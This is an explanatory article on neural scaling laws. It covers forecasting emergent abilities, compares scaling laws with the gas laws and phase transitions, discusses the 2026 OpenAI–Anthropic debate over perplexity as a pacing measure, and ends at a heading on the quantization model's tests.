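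Many researchers skip this step and fit a curve from pre-training loss directly to the test score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that used this method and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or suddenly improved. Seemingly minor choices also mattered. Scores on one question-answering test improved smoothly with scale in one research project but changed erratically in another that gave the models fewer options. On CoQA, measuring the loss on different text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts reliable.

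These failures fit the results of Du and colleagues, who kept the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same mix of text, but adds that a lower loss does not always mean a better score. Even with fixed data, a threshold is hard to forecast from loss. Someone with only the 28 smaller models would have seen flat scores on MMLU and had no way to tell that improvement would start at a loss of 2.2.

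#### Newer methods

The more successful recent methods look for signs of progress on the task itself. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models expert solutions and measured how well they predicted each token, for instance whether the expert's next token was among their top five guesses. A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognize an important step in the solution. Across 18 models and six hard benchmarks, rankings based on loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, while a combination of the new measures reached 0.81. The researchers also used such measures early in training to predict later scores over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

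van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, came closest to forecasting a jump. They made a test easier in small steps, so that even weak models got some questions right. In one version they showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and in another the whole solution with some words hidden. A third version mixed in the predictions of a stronger model that had seen the solution. For three-digit addition, a similar hint might be the first digit of the answer.

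The score rose smoothly with the amount of help, H, and more help had much the same effect as more training compute, C. They fitted both together:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is again an S-shaped curve, A and B are its upper and lower limits after rescaling, and F is a floor for guessing. The βs are fitted constants, and the ratio β₂/β₁ converts between help and the logarithm of compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

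They tried this on GSM8K with a family of models of up to 25 billion parameters, the largest trained with 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Without hints, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with no more than 10²⁰ operations, using the stronger model's predictions as hints. Their forecast for the largest model was within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12. On GSM8K and two harder tests, across several model families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

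This supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because GSM8K is one of the benchmarks on which Du and colleagues found a threshold. Small models were evidently improving on it while their scores stayed near zero. The result does not settle the matter for MMLU, where the threshold remained even with continuous scores. The forecasts were also made after the large models already existed, and the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. OpenAI could have written out the steps of addition in 2020, but it had no stronger model.

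*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that learned from the records of many open models to predict how test scores continue. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But an average over many tasks can be low even if the forecasts miss the few sudden jumps.

Changes inside a model may also give advance warning of a new ability, at least during a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language and recorded when they learned to continue repeated sequences. The attention head that copies information about the previous token, the first part of the induction mechanism, formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared. A rule based on the loss gave only 50 steps' warning. But in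 a language where such heads were useful for something else, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn the ability.

These forecasts for toy models were about training time, not about what a larger model would do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that small models of the same size may or may not learn a task depending on their random starting values, so chance also limits any forecast for a single model.

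## Whether scaling laws resemble the gas laws and thermodynamics

Test scores are hard to forecast, but the loss falls along simple curves over a million-fold range of model sizes. In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their formulas might be analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the large-scale properties of a gas without using nearly any details of its molecules. They hoped someone would find "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". The comparison fits in one respect, because a transformer's loss depends little on its shape, but it is weak in most others. The exponents change with the kind of data, the results depend on how well people tune the training, and the formulas have no counterpart to temperature.

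### The gas law and its explanation

The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles (about 6 × 10²³ molecules each) and T the temperature above absolute zero. The constant R is 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin for every gas. One mole of either helium or nitrogen fills about 22.4 litres at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure. Halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure.

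Experimenters pieced this law together from measurements, starting in the 1660s, long before anyone could explain it properly. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, also deals in such bulk quantities and doesn't need to mention molecules. Statistical mechanics came later and derived the bulk behaviour from the motion of the molecules. For the gas law, the derivation is short:

1. A molecule pushes on a wall of its container each time it bounces off. A faster molecule pushes harder and also returns sooner, so its average push grows with the square of its speed, as its kinetic energy does.
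2. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules shows that PV is two thirds of their total kinetic energy.
3. The average kinetic energy of a molecule is proportional to the temperature. Substituting this into step 2 gives PV = nRT.

This explains why the kind of gas doesn't matter. A hydrogen molecule has about one-fourteenth the mass of a nitrogen molecule, but at the same temperature it moves about 3.7 times as fast, so its average kinetic energy is the same. The derivation also shows that temperature is a measure of this energy. Physicists can tell from the derivation when the law will fail, because it ignores the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. Both matter at high pressure, and physicists can correct for them.

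### The argument behind the comparison

Kaplan and colleagues made the comparison in a few sentences and did not defend it at length. Spelled out, the reasoning would be something like this:

1. The loss depends on a few large-scale quantities, namely parameters, training text and compute.
2. It hardly depends on details such as the number of layers.
3. The same kind of formula fits text, images and other data.
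4. In physics, regularities like these turned out to reflect an underlying theory.
5. Scaling laws are therefore probably laws of the same kind, and someone should be able to derive them.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. It would still be a decent reason to look for a theory, which is mostly what Kaplan and colleagues wanted. They acknowledged that they didn't have one, and called the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious".

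### How little the shape of a network matters

Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the model's shape. Changing the ratio of width to number of layers by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The number of attention heads also made little difference.

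A 3% difference in loss is more significant than it sounds, because loss changes slowly with every factor. By the formula for model size, a model with about a third fewer parameters would also have a 3% higher loss. A difference of a third in size is small compared with the 117-fold growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it would still matter to a company paying for the training.

Models with a single layer did not fit the trend, and Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their fits. The curve for compute has a visible bump where the best model changes from one layer to two. The bump may be related to induction heads, which need at least two layers, though nobody had described them in 2020.

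The type of network also matters. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later tokens. The insensitivity to detail therefore applies to transformers with reasonable proportions, not to neural networks in general. The gas law applies much more widely, since at low pressure it holds for hydrogen, argon and methane alike.

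### Other texts, images and video

Kaplan and colleagues trained the models in their 2020 study on web pages, but also measured the models' loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. The loss fell as a power law in model size on each of these, with nearly the same exponent. This is weaker evidence of a general law than it seems, because the results all come from the same trained models. A model that gets better at predicting English on web pages will probably get better at predicting it in books.

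A stricter test is to train new models on other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this with images, videos, pictures paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They used transformers throughout and had them predict the data piece by piece. For an image, that could mean predicting the red, green and blue values of one pixel after another. Every time, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters plus an irreducible loss E:

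L = E + (N₀/N)^α

The table gives some of the exponents and what they imply.

| Data | Exponent α | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.24 | 58% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 58% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 60% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 69% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 74% |
| Language | 0.07 | 85% |
| Captions of images | 0.04 | 92% |

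For language and captions, the fits have no irreducible loss, so the last column refers to the whole loss.

The shared form is impressive, and later work has extended it. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) describes the same kind of law for models that compress pictures. But the exponents in the table differ by a factor of six, whereas the gas constant R is the same for every ideal gas. The three image rows even use the same collection of photographs, shrunk to different sizes, and the exponent nearly halves from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels.

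Henighan and colleagues found one exponent that was nearly the same in every domain, so it looked like a good candidate for a universal constant. The best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.64 to C^0.75, and the figure for language, taken from Kaplan and colleagues, was C^0.73. Later studies lowered the language exponent to about 0.50 and traced the error to how Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models and counted parameters. Largely the same team produced the image and video figures in the same year, so part of the agreement may come from shared methods.

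The best model shape also depended on the type of data. The best ratio of width to number of layers was about 10 for images, video and mathematics, and about 100 for language. GPT-3's ratio is 128.

### What a gas has and a network lacks

The constants in the scaling laws depend on the tokenizer. In WebText2 a word averages 1.4 tokens, so the loss per word is 1.4 times the loss per token. Because the exponent is so small, switching to loss per word raises the constant Nc in the formula for model size from 8.8 × 10¹³ to about 7 × 10¹⁵, but leaves the exponent unchanged. This alone is no objection to the comparison with the gas laws, since the value of the gas constant R also depends on the units. The exponent's dependence on the data is a more serious objection, because no change of units would turn an exponent of 0.24 into 0.07.

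Another difference is that a network reaches the loss on the curve only if someone has tuned its training well, whereas a gas left alone in a closed box settles into the same state however it started. Kaplan and colleagues warned that they might have missed an important setting, and Porian and colleagues later found one, a warm-up that was too long for small models.

People can also beat the curve by improving the training method, whereas the gas constant R stays the same however skillfully a gas is handled. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI ability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He was talking about ability, not loss, but his point fits poorly with the idea that a few bulk quantities decide the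 outcome.

A power law is also weak evidence of any particular mechanism, because many processes produce one. The error in an average of random measurements, for instance, falls with the square root of their number, so taking four times as many measurements halves it. This is ordinary statistics and holds for almost any source of error. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that power laws have many sources and mentioned older statistical methods whose error also falls as a power of the amount of data. In their formula, a million-fold increase in parameters reduces the loss by a factor of only 2.9, so other curves could fit nearly as well, though the few they tried did not.

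The power law for language must also end at the irreducible loss. The ideal gas law fails in some conditions too, such as when a gas is close to condensing, so this limit doesn't spoil the comparison. But physicists understand why the gas law fails and can estimate when, whereas nobody knows what the irreducible loss is for language. Researchers can estimate it for simpler data, such as 8 × 8 images. By the fit of Henighan and colleagues, a billion-parameter model of these images has a loss only about 4 nats per image above an irreducible loss of about 600. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with GPT-3's results.

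Early experimenters with gases had a similar problem with temperature. A plot of a gas's volume against its temperature in degrees Celsius is a straight line that misses the origin. Volume is proportional to temperature only when temperature is measured from −273 °C. Experimenters located this zero by extending the line, and different gases gave nearly the same answer. Extending the loss curve has given less consistent estimates of its floor. Even the two fits to the same DeepMind data put it at 1.69 and 1.82 nats.

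The deepest difference is that PV = nRT relates the properties of a single body of gas at one moment, which an experimenter can compress, warm and return to its original state, whereas each point in a scaling law is a separate network trained from scratch. Heat flows between two bodies until their temperatures are equal, but nothing comparable happens between two networks. The scaling laws also include no conserved quantity like energy. Some theories of training define such quantities, but these are additions to the scaling laws. The temperature setting in language models, which controls how randomly a trained model picks its next token, is unrelated to the scaling laws.

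Entropy is the closest real link between scaling laws and thermodynamics. Henighan and colleagues interpret the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data, meaning the average surprise that would remain for a perfect model, and the rest as extra surprise from the model's imperfect probabilities. This entropy has the same mathematical form as the entropy of a gas in statistical mechanics. But it is a property of the text and has no corresponding temperature or energy, so one can derive little thermodynamics from it.

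### Critical phenomena and Moore's law

Critical phenomena are in some ways a better analogy from physics. When a sealed container of liquid and vapour is heated, the densities of the two approach each other and become equal at a critical temperature. Just below that temperature, the difference in density follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. The exponent is the same for carbon dioxide and xenon, and also for the magnetization of certain magnets. Physicists call this universality, and in the 1970s they explained it by showing that most microscopic details stop mattering when a system is described on larger and larger scales. The exponent depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system.

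Scaling laws resemble the power laws seen near a critical point more than they resemble PV = nRT. They have fractional exponents, and some details don't matter. But exponents in physics fall into a limited number of classes, whereas the exponents Henighan and colleagues measured changed when they resized the same photographs. Critical power laws also hold only close to the critical point, so an experimenter has to set the temperature carefully, while scaling laws don't need to be tuned this way.

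The exponents might vary because each dataset has something like its own dimension. Kaplan and colleagues mention that in some simpler statistical models, the exponent is very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. Taken literally, that would mean language has about 14 relevant features and tiny images have about 4, so it can only be a loose guide. An exponent that researchers have to measure separately for each dataset is also not universal in the physicists' sense.

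Scaling laws can also be compared to Moore's law, which does not follow from any law of nature. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. The trend held for decades, but it depended on steady investment, and chip makers used it as a target. Scaling laws also depend on human effort, since the curves describe networks that engineers have tuned well.

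Moore's law describes change over time. Nobody could obtain the chips of 1985 in 1975 by spending more, because the methods for making them did not exist yet. A scaling law is much more like a law of nature, because it relates the loss to what goes into one training run, and a laboratory can check it within weeks by training a few models of different sizes with the same method.

Progress in loss over the years resembles Moore's law but has been less regular. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses over time, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.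 OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The acceleration isn't evidence against the scaling laws, because they don't predict how quickly companies will increase compute or improve their methods.

### Whether loss is the quantity that matters

Temperature and pressure are useful because they determine other properties of a gas, such as its density and how much it will expand when heated. If loss were a similar quantity, we could tell from it how capable a model is. In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed, for a practical reason, about whether loss works this way.

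Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses to support his proposal that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. They would also agree on limits and not pass them until they had become measurably better at understanding and monitoring what AI does. Pachocki matched abilities to log-perplexity, another name for the loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and a later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

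These values are not comparable with the 1.73 nats predicted for GPT-3, because OpenAI measured them on its own code. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph and explains that, given their training text, their ability to predict code would be a poor guide to their general ability. A model's loss varies with the kind of text it is measured on, which is a problem for the analogy because a gas has only one temperature.

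Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But current models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for things like solving a problem or writing working code. The loss that OpenAI tracks does not depend on this second stage. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, with ability measured by an index that combines many benchmarks:

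| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

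Pachocki had conceded this weakness, and the objection seems decisive for finished models. It applies much less to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because neither went through reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues found that pretrained models with the same design and training text had about equal scores when their losses were equal. Within such a family, loss behaves a little like a temperature, because it determines many other things about the model.

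Comparing different model families is harder. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, note that tokenizers create systematic differences in perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers scores from different laboratories not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Measuring the loss per character is one way to manage the tokenizer problem. Differences in training text are more difficult to correct for, because a developer could lower its loss by training on text similar to the test. Kaplan warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

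Even if losses were perfectly comparable, nobody could tell from them which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

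Equal drops in loss may not be equally important either. Suppose the floor for loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60 (an invented figure, since the real one is unknown). A drop from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, but an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of it. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Results from the image models of Henighan and colleagues give this some support. When fine-tuned to recognize what was in a picture, larger models kept improving along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting the pictures had almost stopped falling.

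## Whether a jump in ability is a phase transition

Wei and colleagues called the sudden rise in some test scores a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as the freezing of water. Physicists define the term precisely and have standard tests for it, so the comparison can be checked. No experiment so far has shown that the abilities language models gain as they get larger meet the definition. The best evidence for real phase transitions comes from how small networks learn an artificial kind of arithmetic and how a trained model's text changes with its sampling temperature.

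### The definition in physics

An iron magnet works because its atoms, which act like tiny magnets, mostly point the same way. Heating weakens this alignment, and at about 770 °C it vanishes. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter changes. The net alignment, or magnetization, is the order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other.

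The iron's transition is continuous, so the magnetization falls to zero without a jump, following a power law near the critical temperature. Freezing is a first-order transition. Its order parameter, the regularity of the molecules' arrangement, jumps from zero in the liquid to a high value in the solid, and the two states can coexist, as ice and water do at 0 °C.

Strictly speaking, neither kind of transition can happen in a finite system. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in a Large Language Model*, illustrate this with the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms can point only up or down. With a finite number of atoms, the magnetization falls smoothly as the temperature rises. The fall gets steeper with more atoms, but it becomes a true break only when their number is infinite. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009)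 gives the mathematical reason. The model's properties follow from a sum with one exponential term for each possible arrangement of the atoms. Each term is smooth, so any finite sum is smooth too, but an infinite sum can have a break. Transitions in real materials are therefore slightly rounded, as *Theories of Matter* (2010) notes, but a magnet has so many atoms that its transition looks sharp.

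Computer simulations involve far fewer atoms than real materials, so physicists simulate systems of several sizes. If a change sharpens around a fixed temperature as the system grows, it is probably a phase transition. If it stays rounded however large the system gets, they call it a crossover.

### Why the GPT-3 series cannot show a transition

Wei and colleagues' definition of a phase transition requires the change to be unforeseen. In physics, a phase transition can be predictable, as the freezing of water is. Wei and colleagues' definition also doesn't mention an order parameter or infinite system size, which are part of the definition in physics.

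A steep curve alone is weak evidence of a phase transition, because all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. This may also explain a curve that gets steeper as the task grows. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the share of fully correct five-digit answers rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 63% to 98%. For 50-digit answers, p only has to go from 95.5% to 99.8%. The rise is sharper only because more independent digits must all be right, whereas a magnet's transition sharpens with size because its atoms influence one another. The model's threshold also keeps moving towards 100% as answers get longer, while a magnet's settles at a fixed temperature as the magnet grows.

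A convincing case for a phase transition in a language model would therefore need:

- a named order parameter, preferably a continuous one
- a change in it that sharpens around a fixed value of the control parameter as the system grows
- either consistent critical exponents, for a continuous transition, or two coexisting states, for a first-order one.

The GPT-3 series cannot provide this evidence. It has no models within the 13-fold gap in size where scores on three-digit addition jump. It also has only one model of each size, so the series doesn't show how much scores would vary if OpenAI trained the same model again.

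More models would not fully solve the problem, because the number of parameters would have to serve as both the control parameter and the size of the system. An experimenter can heat a small magnet and a large one through the same temperatures and compare the curves. With language models, there is only one curve unless researchers find another measure of system size to vary. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that networks with different numbers of parameters are different kinds of system, not smaller and larger versions of the same one.

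### Changes with model size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much a model's ability depends on chance. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 copies of a small transformer with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

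At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one, with few in between. As models grew, the share of copies scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when the high cluster became larger than the low one. A researcher who trained only one copy per size could see either a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The high cluster appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. These models were well below the size at which most copies succeeded. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

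Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from Qwen2.5, an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters. They randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then continued training on different mixes of news text and MMLU practice questions, training 80 copies on each mix.

| Share of practice questions in the mix | MMLU scores of the 80 copies |
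|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| over 20% | all around 25% or above |

Guessing gets 25%, so a score near 0% means a copy did not answer in the required format. The clusters mainly separate copies that had learned the format from copies that had not. Learning the format is a modest ability, and all 80 copies of a version with 1.5 billion parameters learned it from the 10% mix.

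The two clusters resemble the coexisting states of a first-order transition. The shift between them is gradual, but this is compatible with such a transition, because in a small physical system the chance of finding each state also shifts gradually with temperature. In a real transition, however, the range of temperatures over which this happens shrinks towards a single point as the system grows, and Zhao and colleagues did not test for a similar narrowing.

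Clusters can also form because training can end in either of two solutions. In another of their experiments, models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can bark has eaten" into "Has the dog that can bark eaten?", while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces nonsense. Three-layer models followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

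These experiments don't show a phase transition, but they weaken the evidence from GPT-3, because when researchers compare a single model of each size, part of any jump may be luck.

### Changes during training

A model of fixed size can also change suddenly during training. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They repeated the training with five seeds and examined text the model generated at different stages.

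The training loss fell smoothly, but several other measures changed together around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if correct words occur rarely and at random. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below 1, while the ratio for misspelled words rose from below 1 to about 1.

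They take the timing as evidence of a real reorganization, since the measures are continuous and capture different things. But all the measures come from the same generated text, and the two ratios would swap even without a reorganization. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for misspelled ones. As q rises from near 0 to near 1, the first ratio falls from about 1 to about 0 and the second does the reverse, however gradually the model improves.

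Hong and Hong found a fairly quick change in spelling, which may or may not be a phase transition. They tested only one model size, so they could not check whether the change sharpens in larger systems. They left that test and the critical exponents to future work.

#### Grokking

Researchers have come closer to a proper test with grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. The standard task is addition on a clock with p hours. If p is 97, for instance, 60 + 50 = 13.

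Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, 2026) estimated five critical exponents for grokking in 30 runs of a two-layer network. They treated training time as the temperature and the sum of the squared parameters as the order parameter. They also calculated the exponents by merging neighbouring neurons into blocks and following how the connections between blocks changed, as physicists do with groups of atoms. The two sets of values agreed within 10%.

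The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For three of the exponents, Chen and colleagues fitted power laws to measurements whose distance from the critical moment varied by only a factor of about three, and many smooth curves look like a power law over such a short range. Their order parameter is also nonzero on both sides of the change. They present the result as an effective description of grokking, not as proof that it is a phase transition.

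Bi and colleagues ran the test missing from the other experiments. They used a two-layer transformer of fixed size and treated p, the number of hours on the clock, as the system's size. The control parameter was the share of all possible sums that the network saw in training. As the order parameter, they measured how strongly the network's internal representations were concentrated in a few directions. They trained 50 copies for each combination of 13 values of p and 10 training shares, then ran a closer study with values of p up to 397.

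The change sharpened as p grew. One statistic should be equal for all system sizes at a transition, and it was nearly equal across values of p when the training share was about 40%. The variation between copies also peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p, whereas in a crossover it would level off. The evidence on the kind of transition was mixed. One statistic gave weak evidence of a first-order transition in the largest systems, but the copies did not fall into two groups.

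This is good evidence for a transition, though p varied less than eightfold and the researchers compared the transition with only one simple formula for a crossover. They measured networks near the end of training and varied the amount of data, so this isn't strictly a change during training. The evidence also concerns one artificial task, and nobody has run an equivalent test on a language model's arithmetic.

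### Changes with sampling temperature

A program that generates text applies a sampling temperature T by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and produce nonsense at high ones.

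Nakaishi and colleagues tested whether the change from repetition to nonsense is a phase transition. They generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2 at each temperature and replaced every word with its part of speech. Then they measured whether a proper noun at one position made another more likely later in the text, and summed these correlations over all pairs of positions.

Below a temperature of about 1, the sum kept growing with the length of the text, while at high temperatures it levelled off. Near T = 1, the correlation fell with distance roughly as a power law, and the mix of parts of speech took longest to settle, just as physical systems settle slowly near a critical point. A later version of the paper reports similar behaviour in newer models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages. An untrained model did not show this behaviour,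 so it comes from what the model learns.

This change with sampling temperature fits the physical definition of a phase transition better than anything else found in language models. Temperature is the control parameter, text length is the system size, and the correlation that remains at long distances can serve as the order parameter. But the texts were only up to about a thousand words long, so the change could still be a crossover that would level off in longer texts.

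Other researchers disagree about where the transition is and whether there is one. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports sharp changes at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, using a different measure. The paper describes the second as probably a crossover, because it also appears in a program that picks words only by their overall frequency.

In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) showed that a power law can appear without any critical temperature. They built an artificial language in which every 1,024-token text is the bottom row of a tree, roughly as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. They could calculate the exact probability of each next token, so training errors could not affect the result. The correlations followed a power law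 at every temperature they tried.

The tree explains why. Two tokens are related only through the lowest branching point they share. If each extra level multiplies the information that one token carries about the other by λ, and tokens r places apart are connected through about log₂ r levels, the information is proportional to

λ^(log₂ r) = r^(log₂ λ)

which is a power law in r. With λ = 1/4, for example, it falls as 1/r².

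The power law that Nakaishi and colleagues found near T = 1 is therefore weak evidence of a critical point. Their stronger evidence is that correlations keep adding up at low temperatures but stop doing so at high ones. Kühn and Rosenow saw no such difference in their language, but its fixed tree is much simpler than the structure of real text.

Nakaishi and colleagues also found that models predict real text best at T = 1, and took this as a sign that human language itself is critical. But training minimizes the loss at T = 1, so a well-trained model should do best there whether or not language is critical.

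Even if the transition is real, it happens in the output of one trained model when someone changes a setting, and the model gains no ability from it. It therefore isn't evidence that the ability to do arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 through a phase transition.

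## Attempts to derive the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find a theory underlying their formulas, as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. Four years later, the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood, with at least three proposed explanations. There are now more, and nearly all of them predict a power law. Many processes produce power laws, so a better test of an explanation is whether it predicts the right exponent. Two recent theories predict roughly the right exponent for language models, but in one it comes from the text and in the other from the design of the network.

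### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain why the loss falls smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. They made three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and a model either has or lacks each one.
2. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
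3. The frequencies with which they help follow a power law. The *k*-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. For a model with the first n skills, the loss above the irreducible loss E is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks:

L − E ∝ (n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α / α

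This is a power law in the number of skills. The table shows the results for α = 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for model size. Both percentage columns are shares of the excess loss of a model with no skills.

| Skills learned | Excess loss remaining | Reduction from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 0.0004% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 0.00003% |

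Each skill appears all at once but changes the total loss far too little to see on a graph, so abilities can emerge suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth.

Michaud and colleagues derived a law for model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can learn is then proportional to its parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α.

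For data, they assumed that a skill has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text before a model learns it. In D tokens, skill k appears about D × k^−(α+1) times, up to a constant factor. The rarest skill that appears often enough to be learned has a rank n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent because learning rarer skills takes disproportionately more text. With an α of 0.076, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but about 12 times the data.

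On this theory, a test score jumps if the skills it depends on are about equally common, and rises gradually if some are much rarer than others. GPT-3 could hold 117 times as many skills as GPT-2, and three-digit addition could be one of them. Forecasters could predict when a model would gain an ability if they knew how often that ability helps to predict the training text.

#### Tests of the skills theory

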